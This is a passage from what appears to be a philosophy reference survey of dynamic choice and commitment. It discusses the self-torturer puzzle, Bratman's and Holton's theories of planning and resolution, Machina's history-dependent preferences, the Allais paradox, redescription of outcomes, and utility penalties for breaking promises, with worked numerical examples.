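An agent can get into similar trouble even if its preferences stay the same. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a hypothetical man wearing an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1000. Once a week he can try all the settings before returning to his own and deciding whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. But the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at setting 0 with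 nothing than at setting 1000 with $10 million.

His preferences form a loop, so whichever setting he considers stopping at, he prefers another. If he follows his preference every week, he ends up in agony. Quinn thought most people were like this in some way. One more bite of food gives pleasure and makes no visible difference to anyone's figure, but a great many bites together make a visible difference.

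The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think the man is wrong about some of the individual steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain Arntzenius and McCarthy's argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose he describes his pain many times at each setting. He describes the lowest and highest settings differently, so his descriptions must change somewhere in between. For example, he might call the pain moderate 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next. He should take this as evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more. At some point, the extra pain he should expect from another step will outweigh the money. If this is right, he should stop there, and he doesn't need a theory of plans to see why.

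Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this gives the wrong answer for one-off offers. Suppose a man has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, but if each step has a fixed value regardless of context, he should refuse, just as the self-torturer should stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman want a theory that lets the man with back pain accept and still requires the self-torturer to stop before the end.

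### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman's answer to both problems comes from a broader theory of why people plan. They plan because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other and organise their own activities over time. Plans help with this only if people do not keep reopening them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman therefore argues that intentions should resist reconsideration, often through habit. For example, someone who has decided to take the train to work does not reconsider at every bus stop. Bratman judges such habits by their general effects, so leaving a plan alone can be reasonable even when thinking again would have led to something better.

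This doesn't help the diner who has already started to reconsider. Bratman thinks the usefulness of stable plans still creates a presumption in favour of the one-glass policy, so the diner needs a reason to change it. But a clear present preference for something else is normally reason enough. Keeping to a policy regardless would be what he calls "policy worship".

Bratman therefore adds a condition about regret, which Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, divides into two parts. If the agent keeps to the plan, it will be glad at the plan's end that it did, and if it abandons the plan, it will regret doing so. The diner meets both. Bratman argues that planners normally identify with how they will see things later, so the diner's knowledge that they would regret the second glass can undermine their present preference for it.

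The condition has the opposite result in the toxin puzzle. Once the money is in the bank, the person would regret drinking the toxin, so Bratman's theory does not support drinking it. The theory also does not support Gauthier's farmer in returning his neighbour's help if the farmer cares only about his own harvest, because he will be happier afterwards if he stays at home.

Holton's notes compare Bratman's view with two simpler ones. All three hold that people should not form an intention that they expect they ought to drop when the time comes. On the sophisticated view, what they ought to do then depends on their preferences at that time, so the diner cannot rationally resolve to have one glass. On the view Holton calls strong resolution, it depends on the preferences they had when they made the resolution. He worries that this leaves people with little to do at the time of action, as if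 they were machines locked into a plan. On Bratman's view, the later preference counts, but expected regret can override it.

Holton also describes a case in which the condition seems too strict. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara. He commits himself to whichever one he is with, then does the same with the other, until nobody trusts him. He clearly ought to choose one and keep to that choice. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret his choice whoever he ends up with, so he fails the second part. If he is discontented, he will be unhappy either way, so he fails the first.

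### Resolutions and changes of mind

Holton treats a resolution as a special kind of intention, one that people form to withstand a change of mind they expect. A plan to catch the early train is an ordinary intention, but someone who knows they will be reluctant to leave a warm bed may also resolve to get up for it. The resolution works if they get up without reconsidering. They have good reason not to reconsider if they expect their judgement to be unreliable at that moment.

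This account avoids part of the puzzle. If the diner never reconsiders the second glass, they don't have to act against a new conclusion that they should drink it. Bratman objects that people often reconsider under temptation and still resist. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises both of them. He argues that someone who forms an intention expects their later self to be "swept along" by a story they see themselves as living out.

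A person may also resist temptation solely because of the future consequences. In his notes, Holton discusses the psychologist George Ainslie's suggestion that someone who gives in now will expect to give in every time. The diner who drinks the second glass could then lose many evenings of work. Holton asks whether one choice is good evidence about later ones. But he adds that a person who refrains from smoking in order to see themselves as someone who can refrain really is refraining. If holding out today makes it easier tomorrow, even an agent that accepts separability has a reason to hold out.

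### Bratman's later view

Bratman later put less weight on acting against a present preference. His *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) argues that expected regret affects a person's present standpoint. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), written for a book published in 2018, develops the idea.

Bratman imagines someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party that evening. At the party, they think it would be better to drink heavily. If they keep the resolution, they act against their own judgment, which looks like a failure to govern themselves. If they break it, they lose the continuity that makes their plans coherent through the day. Bratman suggests that they also aim to govern their own life over time. Because the resolution is part of that life, this aim gives them some reason to keep it even at the party.

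Suppose drinking heavily seems worth 10 to them and stopping at one drink seems worth 8. If the aim adds 3 to stopping, they now prefer to stop, by 11 to 10. If it adds only 1, they still prefer to drink. Bratman accepts that the aim will sometimes be too weak, and that keeping the resolution would then not be self-governance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of this later work, the agent may be under rational pressure to change their present preference, but need not act against that preference.

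Adding value to one option in this way may look like simply liking to keep resolutions, which Bratman thinks would be no more than a concern for mental tidiness. He claims that governing one's life over time is worth wanting in a way that tidiness is not, and compares it to several people acting together. But he rejects McClennen's suggestion that a person's earlier and later selves make a bargain, because the earlier self will no longer be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

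The new aim raises the toxin puzzle again, since drinking the toxin would also continue an earlier plan. Bratman's reply relies on regret. Someone who stops at one drink, as planned, acts together with their earlier self, who made the resolution, and their later self, who wakes up the next day. Someone who drinks the toxin acts against their later self, who will regret it. Bratman thinks this later time matters because the plan includes looking back on how it went.

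Gauthier could answer that the person who drank the toxin may regret the last step but be delighted with the plan as a whole, which made them a millionaire. Bratman asks how they will feel about the decision to drink, given what they believed when they made it. His question separates that decision from the plan that produced the money, and he and Gauthier disagree about whether an agent should do this.

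### Stopping without a plan

Bratman applies the no-regret condition to the self-torturer too. Suppose the man plans to stop at setting 25 but wants to go further when he gets there. Bratman thinks that if the man abandons this plan, he has little reason to expect to keep to any other. He would probably go all the way up and regret it, so he should stop at 25.

Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why he should expect this. Suppose he goes on to 26 and stops there. He has more money, feels no different and is still at a setting he finds acceptable, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Some people may be able to stop only at a point they chose in advance, but a rational person knows that the top setting is unacceptable and can expect to stop before it.

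Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is about what they call vague projects, which people complete through many small actions, none of them essential. Someone writing a book could always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if they did so every time they felt like it, they would never finish. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that such a project requires the writer to work often enough, but not at any particular moment. It also permits the writer to work at moments when, considered alone, reading would be better.

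The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living fairly free of pain. He is rational if he stops somewhere that serves both acceptably, whether or not he planned to stop there. People do this all the time. For example, someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web usually returns with enough time to finish it, without having chosen the exact second in advance. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues more generally that theories of practical rationality should give intentions a far smaller role.

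On this view, a person can act irrationally over a period without making an irrational choice at any moment in it. Hedden, who defends time-slice rationality, draws the opposite conclusion from a case with the same structure, that of the infinitely sliced apple.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution fails for the self-torturer and doesn't extend to most vague projects. If these cases are just versions of the puzzle about when grains of sand become a heap, they give no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White (2017) finds both this solution and solutions based on plans incomplete. Permission to stop at 25 gives the man no reason to stop there, and he faces the same question at 26. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that moving up may always satisfy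 the man's preferences better, but denies that he always ought to move up.

The solution also works only in some cases. In the example with crossing discount curves, the agent chooses once between 50 and 100. It cannot take the 50 now and make up for it with restraint later, so an account of doing something often enough does not help.

### What the resolution adds

Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) discusses how choices made without restraint can add up to a bad result, and how binding and resoluteness can help. Andreou describes a commitment as removing some options from consideration. Someone committed to teaching a class this morning, for example, sets aside lifting weights instead. The worry is that commitment is then either redundant or irrational. If the option the agent committed to is the best one anyway, the commitment isn't needed, and if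 it isn't the best, keeping the commitment seems to be a mistake.

The self-torturer may escape this dilemma because none of his options is best. In later work described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andreou argues that instrumental rationality also depends on people's judgements about which outcomes are acceptable, which go beyond their preferences. The self-torturer can judge that 25 is acceptable and 1000 is not, even though his preferences form a loop. Deciding on 25 then gives him a definite place to stop. But Tenenbaum and Raffman can reply that he could also stop at 26.

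The worry is harder to answer for the diner. *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* examines arguments based on the benefits of a general way of choosing and on cooperation between a person's selves. It concludes that these arguments fail if rationality is judged by the agent's preferences among its options, and that otherwise they either still fail or become redundant. They could be redundant if, for example, the standard is the diner's lasting values and the preference for a second glass misrepresents them. The diner should then refuse the glass whether or not they had resolved to.

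Suppose two people with the same values sit down to dinner. Both will regret a second glass of wine, but only one has resolved not to have it. If the second glass is a mistake because it will be regretted, it is a mistake for both. Bratman can say that the resolution creates the presumption and that regret only stops the present preference from overriding it. He can add that breaking a resolution disrupts a person's life in a way that giving in without having made one does not. But the person who made no resolution also has good reason to distrust a preference that will be gone by bedtime, so the resolution seems to strengthen an existing case against the second glass.

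In the lottery, the agent has no such reason to distrust its preference for the sure money. When it later considers what it knew at the choice node, it will still prefer the $2,400 to the gamble. It would not regret taking the money, so Bratman's condition gives it no reason to gamble.

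## Including the path in the outcome

One can also defend gambling in the lottery by counting the agent's path to the choice node as part of the outcome. On this view, two nodes that offer the same money may call for different choices because the agent reached them by different paths.

The best-known example comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. She tosses, and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, and few people would call her inconsistent.

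Her preference for the coin violates Independence. A toss is a mixture of two outcomes that she ranks equally, so according to the axiom it should be exactly as good as either. Separability would also require her to grant her son's request. After the toss she has the same options as before, when she preferred to toss a coin rather than give the treat directly to either child. If she considered only what lies ahead, she would keep tossing and never give out the treat.

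In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Richard Bradley and Stefánsson explain why she should refuse. If she accepts the result of the first toss, each child had an even chance. If she tosses again because the daughter won, but would have given the son the treat if he had won, the son's overall chance is 3/4 and the daughter's is 1/4. If she would have tossed again then too, another toss now keeps the chances even. So to tell whether a second toss is fair, she has to consider what she would have done if the son had won, even though she can no longer reach that branch of the tree.

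### Holding past risks fixed

Machina turned this idea into a general model of choice in decision trees. He thought of a risk that has passed as consumed, or "borne", rather than "gone in the sense of irrelevant" (quoted in Lotito), although people usually disregard such a risk.

Let V be the agent's ranking of whole prospects at the start of the tree. Suppose it reaches a choice node that it had a probability p of reaching. Its history h consists of the outcomes it might have had on the branches it has left behind, with their original probabilities. The agent then values an option x at the node as

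V(x given h) = V(x with probability p, and the outcomes in h with their original probabilities).

In other words, it puts each option back into the prospect it belonged to at the start and applies its original ranking. In the first tree of the two-stage lottery, h is a 66% chance of $0. In the second, it is a 66% chance of $2,400. The made-up rule from earlier, which deducts $30 for any chance of ending up with nothing, then gives these values at the node:

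| | Gamble | Take the $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| First tree, with its history | $795 | $786 |
| Second tree, with its history | $2,379 | $2,400 |
| Either tree, without its history | $2,396 | $2,400 |

An agent that counts the history as part of the outcome gambles in the first tree and takes the money in the second, as it planned to do in each, so it has no reason to pay the official $5 to bind it. Lotito regards this approach as substantially the same as resolute choice, and it fits McClennen's description of resolve as sensitivity to context. For an expected utility maximiser, the history cancels out and makes no difference.

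With this formula, plans and later choices agree because the agent uses the same ranking throughout. Allais preferences can therefore be dynamically consistent, but the formula does not give the agent a reason to rank its options this way. The mother has such a reason, because fairness depends on what chances the children had. It is less clear why an agent that could now take $2,400 should care about 66 tickets that the official did not draw.

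Regret might provide a reason. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, describes an investor who can sell a share now, with no gain or loss, or hold it. The price will then rise by 5 or fall by 7, after which an investor who held can sell or hold for one more period. The investor has no probabilities for the price changes and, like the regret minimiser in Verbeek's example, picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. That plan is to hold the share now and sell it if the price falls.

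If the price falls and the investor holds on, the share will end up either 4 above the starting price or 16 below it.

| After the fall | Price recovers | Price falls again | Largest regret, counting only present options | Largest regret, counting the chance to sell at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | +4 | −16 | 9 | 16 |
| Sell | −7 | −7 | 11 | 11 |

An investor who considers only the present options will now hold the investment, even though the plan was to sell, but one who still considers the missed chance to sell at the start will sell as planned. Hayashi proves that if an agent considers only the future, choices shaped by regret must sometimes conflict with plans, and notes that considering the past too might prevent the conflict.

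The investor can't go back and sell at the starting price. But how bad they feel about losing 16 may well depend on whether they could have avoided it. If so, the missed chance affects what their future will be like and perhaps belongs in a description of it.

### History in the preferences or in the outcomes

A theorist can therefore account for the path in two ways. Machina's model gives up separability by leaving the path out of the outcomes and making the agent's preferences among them depend on the path. The outcome is "the daughter gets the treat" however she comes to get it, but the mother ranks it differently before and after the toss.

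The alternative is to include the history in the outcome. "The daughter gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her". Before the toss, the mother chooses between tossing the coin and showing favouritism, while afterwards she chooses between respecting a fair result and overturning it. Because her options differ at the two times, she can choose differently without violating separability.

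The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to treat the Allais paradox this way. Suppose an agent ranks prospects by their average payoff, but also regrets getting $0 after giving up a guaranteed $2,400, and this regret is as bad for it as losing another δ dollars. In the second tree, the risky plan is worth $2,409 − 0.01δ and the safe plan $2,400, so the agent prefers the safe plan if δ is more than $900. In the first tree, no plan guarantees anything, so the agent prefers the risky plan, worth $825, to the safe plan, worth $816. It has Allais's preferences about money, yet it maximises expected utility over the richer outcomes. It also does what it planned at both nodes, so it doesn't need to be resolute.

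But this works only if the agent regrets losing money that was guaranteed from the start much more than losing money that became guaranteed along the way. At the choice node, it can take $2,400 for sure in both trees. If it gambles in the first tree and ticket 1 comes up, it has given up a sure $2,400 there too. If it regretted that loss just as much, it would not gamble in the first tree.

Including history in outcomes also makes it impossible to construct some of the decision trees that Hammond's theorem requires. If "getting the treat after winning a fair toss" is an outcome, the theorem requires a tree in which the daughter gets that outcome without a toss, which is impossible. Similarly, nobody can get "$0 after giving up a guaranteed $2,400" in a tree with no guaranteed sum.

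When outcomes include the path, the two Allais trees are no longer identical from the choice node onward, so they can't be compared as Hammond's argument requires. Separability still holds, but it no longer supports Hammond's conclusion. Bradley and Stefánsson think an agent described this way satisfies separability formally but perhaps not in spirit.

### The charge of emptiness

If a richer description can make the mother's choices consistent, it might do the same for anyone's. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone takes the small piece of cake when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium piece when a large one is also offered. This looks inconsistent, since adding a large piece should not make the medium one better than the small one. But the person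 is polite and never takes the largest piece. The inconsistency disappears if the medium piece is described as "the largest piece" in the first choice and "the second-largest piece" in the second.

The new description seems right here. But an agent that plans to gamble and then takes the $2,400 could also claim that it values $2,400 more when it gets the money by changing its mind. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without limits on such descriptions, expected utility theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that zero would no longer be the same as zero.

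If separability were empty, both sides of the dispute about plans would have a problem. Resolute and naive choosers would both satisfy the principle, so nobody could use it to criticise either of them.

Baccelli and Mongin object even to redescriptions that seem reasonable. They point out that the axioms then hold only because they no longer apply. In the Allais case, Independence does not apply to the agent's two choices once the $0 outcomes differ, so it does not support those choices. They also think redescriptions are often incomplete. If a gambler can regret losing on ticket 1, someone who takes the safe option can regret missing an extra $100 on ticket 20, and the result depends on how these regrets compare.

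When they applied existing theories of regret and disappointment to the Allais paradox, they found that a theory could preserve the threatened axiom or produce Allais's preferences, but not both. The two-stage lottery suggests why. Suppose regret depends on what the other plan would have paid on the same ticket. On ticket 1, the gambler misses out on $2,400 in both trees, so regret can't explain why the gambler chooses differently in them. If disappointment depends on what the other tickets would have paid, getting $0 on ticket 50 may be more disappointing under one plan than under the other, and Independence no longer requires the gambler to disregard that ticket.

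Schwarz is more sympathetic to redescription. He would keep the simple expected utility rule and put limits on an agent's utilities. He allows that, for some purposes, it may be more convenient to attach utility only to material goods and change the rule instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, others accept that any set of preferences can fit expected utility theory, and they use the theory to organise what people want and believe. But they can't then use it to show that a preference is irrational.

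### Broome's principle

John Broome's answer in *Weighing Goods* (1991) was to restrict which differences count. In one of his examples, a man called Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a loop. Maurice explains that sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing. He therefore distinguishes staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, which removes the loop.

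Broome's principle is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is reasonable for Maurice to mind being a coward, he has four options and his preferences are consistent; otherwise he has only three, and his preferences are irrational. The principle seems to let the mother count her outcomes as different, since it is reasonable to care whether she treated her children fairly, but not someone who merely likes $2,400 better after a change of mind.

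The principle gives the theory content again, but only if someone can say which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists want to avoid making that judgment, so they follow a moderate version of David Hume's view, on which people may want anything as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome argued that consistency can't be the only requirement. If Maurice may distinguish outcomes however he likes, consistency rules out nothing, and if he may not, rationality must sometimes require indifference between outcomes. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) replies that Broome's argument does not defeat the moderate view. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, takes up Broome's worry in a critique of attempts to save even basic requirements, such as transitivity, by describing outcomes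 more finely.

The philosopher James Dreier raised a different objection, which Baccelli and Mongin endorse. Someone might choose cake exactly as a polite person would without caring about politeness. Politeness would be a good reason for those choices, but it isn't this person's reason, so the choices may really be inconsistent. Dreier instead proposes distinguishing outcomes only when the agent prefers one to the other.

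This leaves the decision to the agent, but someone still has to find out what the agent prefers, and Dreier suggests asking. Baccelli and Mongin think this could work for the cake but not for the Allais paradox, where people may not understand a question about whether one $0 differs from another. They may say they wanted to avoid regret, but regret can influence a choice without making the two $0 outcomes different. Another proposal, which the philosopher Lara Buchak draws from Philip Pettit's work, is to distinguish outcomes by the properties the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs much in practice from asking what the agent prefers.

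Neither test helps an agent that cares only about money and probabilities, no matter who decides. It does not mind cowardice or regret, so getting $0 is the same outcome for it in both trees. If an agent is said to care about having kept a plan, one can again ask whether it really does and whether it should. An agent without such concerns would need to value the chances themselves to distinguish the two $0 outcomes.

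### Valuing chances

Bradley and Stefánsson defend exactly this. They start from an example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which an impartial person must give a good to one of two people and prefers to toss a coin. They suggest that chances have diminishing value, so that half a chance of getting something is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance is worth its square root. An even chance is then worth about 0.71 to each child, and the mother's options compare as follows:

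| What the mother does | Daughter's chance | Son's chance | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to the daughter | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tosses once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Tosses again if the daughter wins | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |

Their own example, with a few details added, is a harder test for fairness. A doctor has one dose of medicine and three patients who need it equally. One is next door. The other two, Beth and George, live further away, and 1% of the dose would spoil on the journey. The doctor can give the whole dose to the neighbour or toss a coin to decide between Beth and George. If she cares enough about spreading the chances, she prefers to toss the coin.

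Suppose Beth wins the coin toss. The doctor can now give 99% of the dose to Beth or all of it to the neighbour, and if she considers only what lies ahead, the neighbour should get it. The same is true if George wins. A sophisticated doctor foresees this and concludes that she cannot use a coin to be fair.

Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people use coins to settle such matters all the time. In their view, the toss benefited both Beth and George by giving each a chance. This benefit lasts after the coin lands unless the doctor gives the medicine to the neighbour, in which case Beth and George would never really have had a chance. The doctor therefore has a reason to follow the coin even after it has landed. She foresees her later choices, as a sophisticated chooser does, and carries out the original plan, as a resolute one does. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz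 calls this combination wise choice.

The doctor could also plan to give the medicine to the neighbour if the coin lands heads and to George if it lands tails. This gives two people an even chance and wastes less medicine on average, so by her own standards it is better than tossing between Beth and George. She would still have to look back to carry out this plan, because after tails the neighbour could use the whole dose, but giving it to him would mean that he had been certain to get it from the start.

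This defence depends on chances being valuable in themselves. Someone who thinks that a chance of medicine matters only because it may lead to medicine will see no reason to respect that chance once the coin has landed. But that person also has no reason to toss the coin if giving the dose to the neighbour wastes less. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a similar point about attitudes to risk in general. If an agent's attitudes to prospects are part of what it ultimately wants, it can do badly in terms of money or other simple outcomes without failing by its own standards.

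### When the risk is resolved

Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Allais preferences can be rational, but they don't use history to defend them. They consider two motives for these preferences, avoiding regret and eliminating risk. At the choice node of either lottery tree, taking the $2,400 eliminates both the risk of getting nothing and the regret that getting nothing would bring, whatever the other tickets would have paid. So an agent with either motive should take the money in both trees.

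They conclude that the agent should also plan to take it, even in the first tree. They reject Reduction, the requirement to rank the plans in a tree as one would rank the same prospects in a single choice. Reduction plays roughly the same role as McClennen's first two conditions together. In a single choice, the agent has to choose while it will probably get nothing whatever it does, but in the two-stage tree it chooses after the draw, when it can make sure of $2,400. An agent that cares about certainty can reasonably treat these as different problems.

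This means caring about when a risk is resolved as well as how large it is. Critics often regard that as irrational, especially when it leads someone to avoid free information. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that people who toss a coin to allocate a good fairly already care about timing. These people have to decide who gets the good on heads before they see how the coin landed, so they have good reason not to look until they have decided.

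Learning something can also change a risk in ways that matter to the agent. Take an urn like the one in Jaffray's example, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. At first, a bet on red has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning. If the agent learns that the drawn ball is not green, the chance could be anything from 1/3, if the other 60 are all black, to 1, if they are all green. An agent who bet on red because they prefer known chances no longer has that reason, so Bradley and Stefánsson think the agent may change their mind. The agent should foresee this and plan accordingly.

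A change to the made-up rule shows how this works in the lottery. Suppose the agent still deducts $30 in one-shot choices with a chance of ending up with nothing, but values the two-stage lottery at 34% of what its choice at the node will be worth to it once it gets there. At the start, taking the $2,400 is then worth $816 and gambling is worth about $815, so the agent plans to take the money and does. It won't pay to have the $2,400 removed, because it would then be bound to gamble, which amounts to a one-shot choice worth $795, minus the fee.

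Such an agent is dynamically consistent, but it still does badly in McClennen's example with the extra ticket, which pays $1 more than the safe plan whatever happens in the draw. Taking the ticket is a one-shot choice, worth only $787 to the agent, so it enters the lottery instead and ends up with $1 less than the ticket would have paid. Bradley and Stefánsson could reply that in return for the dollar, the agent gets to make its choice when certainty is available. But an agent that cares only about the amounts of money it might end up with and their probabilities gets nothing it wants from this.

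## Giving utility to keeping commitments

Unlike the agent in the two-stage lottery, most people dislike going back on their word, and some dislike it even when they gave their word only to themselves. A theorist can add this dislike to an agent's utilities as a penalty, k:

U = u(outcome) − k if the agent breaks a commitment

U = u(outcome) if it does not.

An agent with these utilities considers only what lies ahead and chooses the option it prefers at the time. Its past matters only because it determines whether an act would break a commitment.

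At the lottery's choice node, the agent values the gamble at $3.53 less than the sure $2,400. If it planned to gamble and minds abandoning a plan as much as losing $4, it gambles. This penalty for abandoning a plan works like the contract in which the agent agreed to forfeit $4 for taking the sure money, except that nobody has to draw up a contract or collect the forfeit. In the second tree, the agent planned to take the $2,400, and the penalty gives it another reason to do so. In both trees, the agent does what a resolute chooser would do.

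### One promise at several prices

The two agents behave differently when the utility lost by keeping a commitment varies. Suppose a partner will cooperate if she expects the agent to do its part afterwards. Her cooperation adds 10 to the agent's utility, and following through then subtracts c. If she does not cooperate, the agent gets 0.

An agent with k = 5 keeps its word if c is 4, because keeping it leaves the agent with 10 − 4 = 6 and breaking it leaves 10 − 5 = 5. If c is 7, the agent would break its word, because keeping it leaves 10 − 7 = 3 and breaking it still leaves 5. The partner foresees this and does not cooperate, so the agent gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have had by making a deal and keeping it.

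A resolute agent that uses Gauthier's test keeps a commitment if doing so leaves it at least as well off as never having made one. It follows through in both cases, because keeping the commitment gives it 6 rather than 0 when c is 4, and 3 rather than 0 when c is 7. The partner can rely on this, so the resolute agent gets the 3 that the other agent missed.

Suppose the agent promised to do its part whatever happened, the partner did nothing, and following through would lower the agent's utility by 4. The agent with k = 5 keeps its promise, because losing 4 is better than suffering a penalty of 5. An agent using Gauthier's test compares −4 with 0 and drops the commitment. McClennen's resolute chooser might still follow through, if an unconditional promise was the best plan at the start and the chooser had allowed for the risk that the partner would do nothing.

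Keeping a promise that has brought nothing looks like a weakness of the penalty, but it can also be an advantage. Suppose cooperation has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, following through costs 4 either way, and the partner insists on an unconditional promise. The agent with k = 5 would keep its word even in the unlucky case. She can therefore trust it, and it gets 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 on average. An agent using Gauthier's test would back out in the unlucky case, so she turns it down. (Gauthier's remedy, a policy of giving such promises over many dealings, is no help to someone who has only one to make.)

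| Case | Agent with k = 5 | Agent using Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation worth 10, c = 4 | Keeps its word and gets 6 | Keeps its word and gets 6 |
| Cooperation worth 10, c = 7 | Would break its word, so gets 0 | Keeps its word and gets 3 |
| Promise brought nothing, c = 4 | Keeps its word and loses 4 | Drops the promise and loses nothing |
| Cooperation worth 10 or nothing, c = 4, unconditional promise required | Keeps its word and gets 4 on average | Would sometimes back out, so gets 0 |

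### What the penalty might be

Economists have modelled the dislike of breaking promises mainly as either a fixed loss of utility, like k, or guilt that grows with the gap between what the other person expected and what she gets. Suppose the partner gains 8 if the agent follows through and nothing if it does not, and the agent feels guilt equal to three-quarters of her disappointment. If she was sure of getting the 8, breaking the promise causes guilt of 6, so the agent keeps its word when c is 4 and breaks it when c is 7. If she cooperated but thought the agent had only an even chance of keeping its word, she expected 4 on average. The guilt is then only 3, so the agent breaks its word even when c is 4. Low expectations can therefore prove correct, because they give people less reason to keep their promises.

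Guilt of this kind cannot support a private resolution, because nobody else expects the agent to keep it. It also gives the agent no reason to drink Kavka's toxin, since drinking it benefits nobody. In both cases, the agent has to mind breaking the commitment itself.

In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1991) explained how such a penalty could arise. Someone who adopts a principle such as "never eat snacks between meals" makes each snack stand for all of them. Suppose tonight's snack is worth 3, and the person now expects each of the next 50 to do 0.2 more harm than good. Without the principle, the person compares 3 with 0 and eats the snack. With the principle, tonight's snack also carries the other 50 snacks' net harm of 10, so the person refuses it. In effect, adopting the principle creates a k of 10.

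Part of the link between one snack and the rest is causal. Breaking a principle removes a barrier and discourages the person from trying again, which makes later lapses more likely. It also leads the person to expect them. An agent that looks only ahead can take all this into account, as in Ainslie's explanation of willpower. But Nozick thought eating one snack could also *symbolise* eating the rest, and that this mattered in addition to its effects.

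Nozick called the value an act gets from what it stands for symbolic utility. A compulsive hand-washer may wash because clean hands stand for freedom from guilt, and give the washing some of the value of being free from guilt. People once fought duels because refusing would have stood for a loss of honour. Keeping a promise can also stand for being trustworthy, and someone who cares a great deal about that may value keeping one small promise far more than its consequences would justify. Nozick thought a life without symbolic meanings would be poor, but he also warned that they can lead people to do things with terrible results.

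Symbolic utility behaves differently from k when there is risk. An agent with k = 5 counts a 10% chance of having to break a commitment as an expected loss of 0.5. According to Nozick, a one-tenth chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, because it may not symbolise the goal at all. So he wanted decision theory to treat symbolic utility as a separate component. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) argues that it belongs within ordinary utility theory. The paper draws on Frank Ramsey's 1926 idea of an "ethically neutral" proposition, roughly one whose truth an agent does not care about for its own sake. "I kept my word" is not ethically neutral for someone who values integrity.

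Nozick suggested that symbolic utility might also explain the Allais paradox, because certainty itself means something to people. But this does not help a resolute chooser in the two-stage lottery. Bradley and Stefánsson pointed out that an agent who values certainty has a reason to take the $2,400 in both trees. The agent would gamble in the first tree only if keeping the plan meant more to it than certainty.

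### Fitting k to every case

Perhaps the agent with k = 5 did badly at c = 7 only because its penalty was too small. If k can vary from case to case, it can reproduce Gauthier's test exactly. Let

- K be how well the agent does if it keeps its commitment,
- B be how well it does if it breaks it, leaving out the penalty, and
- N be how well it would have done if it had made no commitment.

An agent using Gauthier's test keeps the commitment if K is at least N, and otherwise does whatever is now best. An agent whose utility drops by k when it breaks a commitment keeps it if K is at least B − k. These rules agree in every case if k equals B − N, the amount the agent would have gained by making the commitment and then breaking it, or zero if that amount is negative.

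In the worked case B is 10 and N is 0, so k is 10 and the agent follows through, whether that means giving up 4 or 7. When the promise has brought nothing, B and N are both 0, so k is 0 and the agent drops it. For the farmer whose neighbour has helped him, k is 10 − 5 = 5, and he helps her because he gives up only 2 by doing so. For the farmer whose threat about the lane has failed, k is 0 because he would have ended up maintaining the lane alone whether or not he had made the threat.

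A bribe shows that no ordinary dislike of breaking one's word behaves like this. Suppose everyone knows that a third party will pay the agent 20 to break its word when c is 4. An agent with a fixed penalty of 10 takes the money. Under Gauthier's test the bribe makes no difference, because the agent compares keeping the commitment, which gives 6, with never having made it, which gives 0. To match this comparison, the penalty k must rise from 10 to 30. The agent would have to mind breaking its word more because someone was paying it more to do so. Some people do react to bribes this way, but the agent's dislike would have to grow by exactly the size of each bribe.

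The explanation can also be criticized as empty if the penalty k is chosen separately for each case, since a large enough k can explain any kept promise and a small enough k can explain any broken one. With a fixed k, an observer can make predictions that could prove false. For example, someone who breaks a promise when keeping it would reduce their payoff by 4, then keeps a similar one when doing so reduces their payoff by 7, does not have a constant dislike of breaking promises.

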